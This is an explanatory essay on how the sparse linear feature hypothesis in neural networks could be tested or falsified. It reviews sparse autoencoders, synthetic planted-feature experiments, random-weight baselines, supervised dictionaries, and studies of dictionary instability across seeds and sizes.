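# What could falsify the hypothesis that neural networks compute with sparse linear features

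## The hypothesis, the dictionary and what a failed test can refute

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for the input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation is a vector $x$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and in a large language model $d$ is in the thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, want to split this vector into parts that each have a definite role. Its individual coordinates, or neurons, are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

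The sparse linear feature hypothesis proposes that a neural network computes with features, which are directions in the space of its activations. It also proposes that each activation is a sum of a few features from a very large set.

The idea of meaningful directions goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector separated male words from their female counterparts. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies on some tests but under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after researchers at the AI company Anthropic took it up in 2022. Lee, Canby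 and colleagues count 2 new papers with the phrase in that year and 447 in 2025, and a large part of this literature uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

In symbols, the proposal about activations is

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with few non-zero } a_j .$$

Each $f_j$ is a feature, a vector that stays the same for every input. Each $a_j$ is a number, the strength of that feature on this input. The number of features $m$ may be far larger than $d$. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than dimensions is called superposition.

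Superposition has a price. Give every feature length one, and read the strength of $f_1$ by taking its dot product with the activation:

$$f_1 \cdot x = a_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} a_j \,(f_1 \cdot f_j).$$

The second term is interference from the other features. Suppose every overlap $f_1 \cdot f_j$ has size 0.05 and a random sign, and every active feature has strength 1. With 20 other features active, the interference is typically about 0.22, which is tolerable compared with a signal of 1. With 2,000 active, it is about 2.2, which is too large for the reading to be useful. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is why the hypothesis requires sparsity.

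It is an open question whether large language models store features this way. Superposition would produce neurons with mixed meanings, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such neurons can also arise when the features do not outnumber the neurons.

### What "linear" means

Researchers have used "linear" for several different findings. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* lists three: parallel differences between pairs of words, as with king and queen; probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activation; and steering vectors, which change one property of the output when added to the activation. Researchers who find one of these can't assume they will find the others.

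Chris Olah gave a tighter definition with two conditions in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. The first is composition as addition, which means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. A red square, for example, is represented by the vector for "red" plus the vector for "square". The second is intensity as scaling, which means that a feature at twice the strength has a vector twice as long in the same direction. The definition allows a constant offset that shifts the zero point for all features together.

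An earlier definition from the same group had also required each feature to be one-dimensional, but Olah dropped this requirement after other researchers reported two-dimensional features. He considered the two conditions, addition and scaling, to be what matters. He wrote that "it's back to the drawing board" if they fail, but that most interpretability work can adapt to multidimensional features with little change.

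Olah considered also requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's strength from the activation with little noise, but was unsure how to formalise this condition and left it out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls this property linear accessibility and treats it separately. In the equations above, the sum $\sum_j a_j f_j$ can be exactly right even when interference is too large for any linear function to recover $a_1$. Accessibility matters for the network's computation as well as for researchers, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out an accessible feature in a single step.

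### How researchers train a dictionary

If activations are sparse sums of unknown features, one can try to find the features from the activations alone. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers worked on this problem from the 1990s under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. Given many vectors $x$, they looked for a dictionary, which is a matrix $D$ with one direction per column, and for each $x$ a list of coefficients $z$, nearly all zero, such that $Dz$ is close to $x$. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes a version in which the coefficients must also be non-negative, so that a feature is either absent or present to some degree.

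Solving afresh for the coefficients of each activation is too slow for a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces that search with a small network of two parts. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which gives the coefficients $z$. The decoder multiplies $z$ by the dictionary to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small, on average over a large collection of activations:

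$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Researchers would like to penalise the number of non-zero coefficients, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count stays flat under small changes and so gives training no gradient to follow.

An SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every dictionary column to compensate, so researchers usually hold the columns to length one. Even then, the penalty makes the SAE understate the strength of a feature it has found perfectly. If the activation is $a f$ and the dictionary contains $f$ exactly, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Newer variants avoid this shrinkage. Top-k SAEs keep the $k$ largest coefficients and set the rest to zero, and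 JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry.

Each entry in a trained SAE's dictionary is called a latent. It consists of a direction in the decoder and the encoder's rule for when it fires. Researchers learn what a latent responds to by collecting the text passages on which it fires most strongly. One latent in an SAE trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers forced it to a high value, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Some latents never fire, and these dead latents make up 10 to 50% of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE.

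Training the SAE produces latents, whereas features, if the hypothesis is true, are part of the network, so whether a latent matches a feature has to be checked in each case. The loss doesn't measure what later layers do with the activation, so a low loss is no evidence that the network uses the directions in the dictionary.

### Four claims

The statement that "SAEs work", or that they do not, can concern any of these:

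1. This trained dictionary is right, meaning that its entries match the network's features.
2. Dictionary learning can find the right dictionary, given enough data and suitable settings.
3. The activations have the sparse linear format.
4. The network computes with those features.

The sparse linear feature hypothesis consists of the claims about the format of activations and about computation. A particular dictionary may be wrong because it was too small or its training stopped early, in which case a better run of the same method would have succeeded. The method itself may be at fault if its loss is lowest somewhere other than at the true features. The claim about format may be true and the claim about computation false, if the directions are by-products that later layers ignore. A network may also compute with some linear features even though its activations as a whole do not have the sparse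 format. A wrong dictionary does not refute the claim about format, although there is no correct dictionary to find if that claim is false.

Lee and colleagues precisely define the difference between format and computation for a single feature. Let $y(x)$ be the true value of the feature on an input with activation $x$. The feature is linearly present if, for some matrix $W$ and constant $b$, $Wx + b$ predicts $y(x)$ with an average error no greater than a tolerance fixed beforehand. The network uses the feature if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. A probe can establish linear presence, but establishing use requires an intervention, because an activation can contain information that has no effect on later computation.

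Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from leaving vague how much of the network it covers. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms. In the weak form, networks represent some or many of the features they use as single directions. In the strong form, they represent all or the vast majority of their features this way, so that, with superposition added, the network does little except manipulate these directions. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence for the weak form was considerable and the strong form was much more speculative. Finding many linear features does not show that the rest are linear. But plans to list every feature in a model and check each for danger make sense only if something like the strong form is true. The sparse linear feature hypothesis is close to the strong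 form because it is about whole activations.

The weak form is almost impossible to refute. It claims only that "some" features are linear, so, as Lee and colleagues observe, its defenders can reply that any non-linear feature was not one of them. Their remedy is to state each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. They also quote Smith's strong form as a claim about "all" features, without his "vast majority", which changes what would refute it. One non-linear feature is enough to refute a claim about "all" features, but refuting a claim about "the vast majority" requires counting features, which is hard. Smith gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. An SAE with spare capacity might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination.

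Human interpretability is a further claim, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption. A network might use a direction as the counter in an internal loop, and that direction could satisfy addition and scaling perfectly without corresponding to anything in the input or output text. Researchers who grade a dictionary by how easily people can label its latents are testing this assumption along with the others, so an unlabelled latent is not by itself evidence against the sparse linear format.

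### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction a physicist also needs premises about the instruments and about the rest of physics. When the prediction fails, logic shows that something in the bundle is false and does not show which part. With $H$ for the hypothesis, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ for the auxiliary assumptions and $P$ for the prediction,

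$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg P \Rightarrow \neg (H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n).$$

A common test of an SAE measures explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. Suppose a team expects 95% with 50 latents active per token and gets 75%. The expectation depended on all of the following:

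- Activations at this layer are sums of about 50 features, or fewer, from a fixed list.
- The dictionary has room for every feature that occurs in the data.
- One linear map and a threshold are enough to tell which features are active.
- Training came close to the lowest possible loss.
- The text in the test resembles the text in training.

Only the first line of the list is part of the hypothesis, and even there the number 50 is a guess. The 75% result refutes the list as a whole.

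To test whether the latents are the network's own features, the team needs further premises. The true features must give the lowest loss, and the data must vary enough to reveal them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the second requirement precise: whenever a set of features is active together, their strengths must vary so that none is fixed by the others. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, a single latent with a direction between theirs would reconstruct the data as well as two latents, and no amount of training would separate the features. Such premises are hard to state correctly. When the researchers translated their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, they found that their original assumption about the data's diversity was too weak.

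A test of linearity can fail because an auxiliary assumption is wrong. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello, and tested whether its activations represented the state of the board linearly. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" on the same model reached 99%. The low accuracy came from a wrong assumption about which feature the model had, not from a failure of linearity. I think this repair is convincing because the new assumption led to a prediction that could have failed but didn't, though such evidence is rarely available.

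 The philosopher Imre Lakatos later built a general standard for judging repairs on that difference.

A successful test can mislead in the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists linear representation and sparsity among the assumptions behind dictionary learning, but an SAE returns a dictionary whether or not they hold. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises the same worry about methods that match a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. A flexible non-linear map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, while the match from a linear map followed the network's performance more closely. The researchers were inclined to count this in favour of linear representation, but said they could not formalise the intuition.

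### Three rays in a plane

An example small enough to solve by hand shows a test failing while the format is exactly right. Let the activations lie in a plane, and let the network have three features of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

On each input, exactly one of the three features is active, with some positive strength. All three occur equally often and with the same range of strengths. The features are in superposition because three of them share two dimensions, and their activity is as sparse as possible.

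A dictionary with two entries, non-negative coefficients and no constant offset cannot reconstruct the activations of all three features. If only one entry may be active at a time, the best choice is to copy two of the features, such as $f_1$ and $f_2$. The dictionary then reconstructs activations on those two rays perfectly. For an activation $a f_3$, the dot product with each entry is $-a/2$, so any positive coefficient increases the error and the best reconstruction is zero. The dictionary therefore explains at most two thirds of the variance. Allowing both entries to be active helps only in part, because non-negative combinations of two directions fill a wedge narrower than 180 degrees, and no such wedge contains all three rays.

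A third entry removes the error completely. The activations were the same in both fits and the hypothesis about their format was true throughout, so the error came from the false assumption that two entries were enough.

Since $f_3 = -f_1 - f_2$, a dictionary with only $f_1$ and $f_2$ could reconstruct every activation exactly if coefficients were allowed to be negative. A team that looked only at explained variance would then report a perfect score even though the dictionary lacks $f_3$.

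One way to make progress on Duhem's problem is to vary an auxiliary assumption and see how the result changes. The table compares the three rays with activations that point in every direction of the plane equally often, and so have no special directions to find. It shows the share of variance that the best dictionary of each size leaves unexplained, with one entry active at a time.

| Entries in the dictionary | Three rays | All directions equally |
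|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 29% |
| 6 | 0% | 9% |
| 12 | 0% | 2% |

With two dictionary entries, both fits are poor, and a researcher could not tell from the scores alone which plane has features. As the dictionary grows, the error on the three rays drops to zero at the correct size, while the error on the other plane declines smoothly. Such a clean drop is much harder to obtain in a real network, where the correct size is unknown, the space has thousands of dimensions and training is imperfect. A dictionary can also score well just because it is large. In the plane without features, twelve entries already explain 98% of the variance, and Smith repeats a remark by Leo Gao of OpenAI that a wide enough SAE could simply learn one entry for each data point.

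## Dictionaries that fail when the hypothesis is true by construction

A planted-feature experiment repeats the three-ray exercise on a larger scale. Researchers choose the features themselves, generate activations from them and train an SAE on those activations. The claim about format is then true by construction, so any failure of the SAE must have another cause.

### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions as features and built each activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Features were active independently of one another, with strengths usually close to 1.

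The team trained four SAE designs on these activations: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the total number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation from its first few latents alone, and again from larger and larger portions of the dictionary. All four had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per input, so neither too few latents nor the wrong sparsity could explain a failure.

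In one version of the data, every feature was active on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost nothing. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Real features probably vary widely in frequency, so the team also ran a long-tailed version. The most common features were active on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three each recovered 7 to 9%.

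Feature frequencies explain much of this gap. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, and the most common 8% accounted for about 55% of all activity. The most common 43% accounted for nearly 99%, so TopK could miss more than half of the features with almost no increase in its loss. Squared error barely penalizes an SAE for missing a feature that rarely occurs, even if that feature matters a great deal when it does.

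The test was also hard. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that recovery in their synthetic data went from poor to good when the number of dimensions passed roughly $2k \ln(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active. For 3,200 features with 20 active, that is about 200 dimensions, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. The problem was still solvable, since TopK solved it when the features were equally frequent. Real features are unlikely to be independent, which makes them harder to separate.

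How much should a failed dictionary count against the hypothesis? Write $H$ for the hypothesis about format and $F$ for the observation that a dictionary has missed the features. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(\neg H \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(F \mid \neg H)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} .$$

A failed dictionary is weak evidence against the hypothesis because dictionaries often fail when it is true. Three of the four designs failed with $H$ true, which suggests that $P(F \mid H)$ is about 3/4. Even if failure were certain with $H$ false, a researcher who started with 50% confidence in $H$ would only drop to 43% after seeing a dictionary fail. Under the same assumption, the researcher would drop to 5% if dictionaries failed just one time in twenty when $H$ was true. Four designs tested on one kind of synthetic data are a poor basis for an exact probability, but the conclusion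 doesn't depend on one.

### Frozen and random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers judge an SAE by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues examined how well SAEs do on these tests when part of their training is restricted. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept its encoder weights fixed at random values, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder.

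They used three tests besides explained variance:

- For interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from the passages on which it fires most, and a second model uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing blindly scores 0.5.
- For probing, the researchers pick the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and use it as a classifier.
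- For causal editing, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone.

The deliberately limited baseline SAEs scored close to the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, each comparison uses the best baseline for that test, and no single baseline was best on all three. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

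| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models, three layers and several baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better than the baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Many of the gaps are small, though, given that the baselines are partly random.

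The version that matches the trained SAE on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of reaching a given feature's exact direction under the constraint, but partial alignment may be enough for the editing test. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to such a feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

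The SAE with completely fixed directions scored 0.55 on editing, which is poor because an edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5 by leaving every other fact intact. So on this layer, causal editing detects whether an SAE has learned anything about directions. On the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test had almost nothing to detect. Interpretability and probing scores are weaker evidence. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will follow almost any concept by chance, and a probing test that picks the best latent will find one of these. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

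Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing, yet their SAE latents often received automated interpretability scores similar to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

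A further control suggests that the scores depend on each word having a stable vector. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise each time a word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. A random network does give each word a stable vector, so an SAE can find latents that fire on one particular word, and these are very easy to describe. They checked this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas latents from random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

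A high interpretability score therefore shows that a latent responds to something describable in the text, not that training created the feature, let alone that the network computes with it. Even the sparsity might not come from training. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may itself be a sparse mixture of many things and that a random network preserves this structure, or that random networks add sparse structure of their own. They leave open which explanation is right.

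### Locating the fault

Independent random features only crudely approximate what a language model stores. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Many features form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Some exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal, and others tend to occur together.

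None of the five SAE designs recovered the features well. The researchers treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Logistic regression, a linear probe trained on the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probe could therefore detect the features, but the SAEs failed to extract them fully. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK again did best. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance with 20 latents active, but the average similarity between a feature and its nearest latent was only 0.32.

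Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the design and training of SAEs, not in the representation hypothesis. This must be true for their data, which they generated to satisfy the hypothesis. Their benchmark reproduces several failures seen in real models, such as SAEs losing to linear probes. For language models, this supports only the weaker claim that the shortcomings of SAEs are enough to cause those failures, and a non-linear format could still be making them worse. Part of the shortfall on the benchmark also comes from giving the SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The researchers did this because they expect any SAE on a language model to be too narrow.

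They also propose building synthetic data in which features are curved or otherwise non-linear. Such data could be used to estimate $P(F \mid \neg H)$, the quantity missing from the calculation above. If SAEs fail in a recognisably different way when the hypothesis is false, a failure on a real model would be much more informative.

An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions, or because its encoder misidentifies which directions are active even though the dictionary is right. The encoder is an obvious candidate because it must identify the active directions in one step, whereas sparse coding does so through many small corrections. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguished these two failures by swapping components. They generated activations from 50 to 10,000 known features and tested each method on combinations of features that never occurred together in training.

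They first gave an iterative sparse-coding algorithm the true dictionary. It worked at every size, and a classifier trained on its output reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, so superposition alone did not make the problem unsolvable. They then kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with the same algorithm. Recovery hardly improved, because the SAE's directions were substantially wrong.

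A more powerful encoder can even hide the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs explained more variance than any other design they tested but matched the true features poorly. When they packed the features more tightly, the SAEs explained more variance but matched the features even less well.

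Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried learning the dictionary with a classical method that alternates between solving for the coefficients and updating the directions. With 100 features and 10 active, its correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. SAEs did not catch up however much data they had. But with 5,000 features the classical method failed too, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 to the true directions. A language model may have millions of features, so this is a serious problem for the claim that dictionary learning can find the right dictionary in practice. It is not evidence against the claim that networks represent features linearly, because the features in these experiments were linear by construction.

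On real activations the gains were small. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, a probe on the raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. We would expect this ordering from the synthetic experiments, but these tasks include no new combinations of concepts, and there are no known features to check the dictionaries against.

### Supervised dictionaries as a control

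The true features of a real network are unknown, but researchers can build a dictionary from labelled examples to use in their place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the parts of the network that solve this task and found that they depend on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

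To get the direction for one value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a],$$

where IO (for "indirect object") is the name that appears once. They then approximated each activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. To change Mary to Alex, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Alex. They counted the edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted the activation from a real prompt about Alex.

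The network could still do the task when it ran on this simple linear dictionary's approximations, and edits made with the dictionary changed the chosen attribute while leaving the others mostly alone. The researchers then tried the same edits with SAEs, removing one latent and adding another. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without that check, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could score perfectly by replacing the whole activation.

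The original SAE design penalises the sum of the coefficients. SAEs of this design trained on these prompts reconstructed the activations well but were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. Those trained on general web text did even worse. TopK SAEs trained on the task came close to the supervised dictionary, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. An SAE with frozen random directions did significantly worse, consistent with the fixed decoder's low editing score on Gemma.

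If a supervised linear dictionary succeeds where an SAE fails, a linear representation exists and the SAE failed to find it. This happened with the original SAEs on this task. Newer SAE designs succeed, which supports this explanation, because changing the SAE would not have helped if the network had stored the names non-linearly.

If both fail, the linear format may be wrong, but there are two other explanations to rule out first. The researchers may have chosen the wrong attributes, as happened with black and white stones in Othello. Or the format may be linear, but a linear reader may be unable to recover the features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million features and 100 active, sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear reader needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. In their synthetic data, linear probes did fail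 on new combinations of features, although every activation was an exact linear sum. Failure of both is therefore strong evidence against linearity only if sparse coding with a good dictionary also fails, and nobody knows how to guarantee a good dictionary for a real network.

The control is limited because supervised directions cover only the properties that researchers supply, a point Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A test on three attributes in sentences built from a template can show that a network uses some linear features, which is the weak form of the hypothesis, but not that whole activations are sparse sums.

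### Negative results on practical tasks

Many researchers lost confidence in SAEs for the more practical reason that simpler methods did the same jobs better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if latents correspond to concepts, they should help probes most when the training data is inadequate. They compared probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations in four situations: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations in all four situations. Adding SAE probes to a pool of other methods gave no consistent improvement. The researchers did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

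In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Lewis Smith et al.) published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Simple baselines also beat SAEs at steering a model's output on AxBench, a benchmark from the same year.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal of AxBench's steering result. It reports that SAEs can perform about as well as LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights, if researchers select and label the latents properly. If this is right, the dictionary contained useful directions, but the earlier procedure picked the wrong ones or mislabeled them. The paper doesn't address the negative results on probing.

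The practical failures count against the claim that these particular dictionaries are right. They also count somewhat against dictionary learning's ability to find the right one, to the extent that the SAEs tested were the best the method can produce. They are only weak evidence against the sparse linear format. Logistic regression is itself a linear method, so its success in the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues is mild evidence that the activations represent the tested concepts linearly. The steering reply supports some dictionary entries and is slight evidence about computation, since pushing on a latent changed the model's output. But a push can change the output even along a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

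## Dictionaries that disagree with one another, and a theory of where they should agree

If a network has one true set of features, several SAEs trained on its activations should learn the same dictionary, apart from the order of the entries. In practice, SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents, and enlarging the dictionary splits broad latents into narrow ones.

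Disagreement between dictionaries is by itself weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis implies agreement only if the true features are the only good dictionary and training finds it. The planted-feature experiments showed that training often misses features that exist. A useful test therefore needs a theory of which latents should recur across dictionaries and which need not.

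### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

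On a layer of Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Adding more seeds on the Pythia layer slowly reduced the share of unmatched latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many seeds were added.

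Some of these orphans are easy to describe. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that training was robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier dictionaries were smaller and used the original SAE design. They also found more overlap between seeds with that design. However, it did much worse than TopK in the name-editing experiments of Makelov and colleagues, so more overlap doesn't make it the better design.

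Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens rather than falling to zero.

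Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for unstable latents firing less often, but deleting the stable ones still damaged the model's predictions far more. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

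They also ran the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. This suggests that reproducibility depends on something GPT-2 learned in training and is therefore a better test than the interpretability scores Heap and colleagues examined.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that some latents are unstable because several features can lie in a shared subspace, such as a plane. Many pairs of directions span the same plane about equally well, so each run settles on different directions in it. They checked this by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted well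 for the unstable latents of other runs.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the planted example. The unstable latents there effectively spread over about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or some 460 dimensions, whereas a plane has two. Another possible explanation is that each run picks a different sample from a large stock of rare features, since samples from one population would also span similar subspaces. With about 1,600 unstable latents per run and a recurrence of at most 5%, the stock would need at least 32,000 features if all were equally likely to be picked, which is a modest number if the hypothesis is right. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have evidence for one possible mechanism, not proof that it produces every unstable latent.

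### Changing the size

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several more specific latents often replace a single latent from the smaller SAE, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the latents of a large SAE are at least basic units by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second SAE broke many of those latents down further. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

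Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a related failure in *A is for Absorption*. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent then often fails to fire on "lion".

A little algebra shows how absorption can arise when the network has both features. Let $a_p$ be the direction of the general or parent feature, with strength $z_p$, and $a_c$ the direction of the specific or child feature, with strength $z_c$. For any number $\lambda$,

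$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

Both sides of the equation give the same activation. If the parent and child have equal strength whenever the child is present, setting $\lambda = -1$ makes the parent's coefficient zero on those inputs and changes the child's direction to $a_c + a_p$. The SAE then reconstructs "lion" perfectly with one active latent instead of two.

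Any pressure towards fewer active latents favours this solution. The same pressure could merge three features that often occur together into a single latent for Einstein. Splitting and absorption are therefore not evidence against the sparse linear format. They count against the method, because its loss can be lowest for a dictionary in which the general feature is missing or incomplete.

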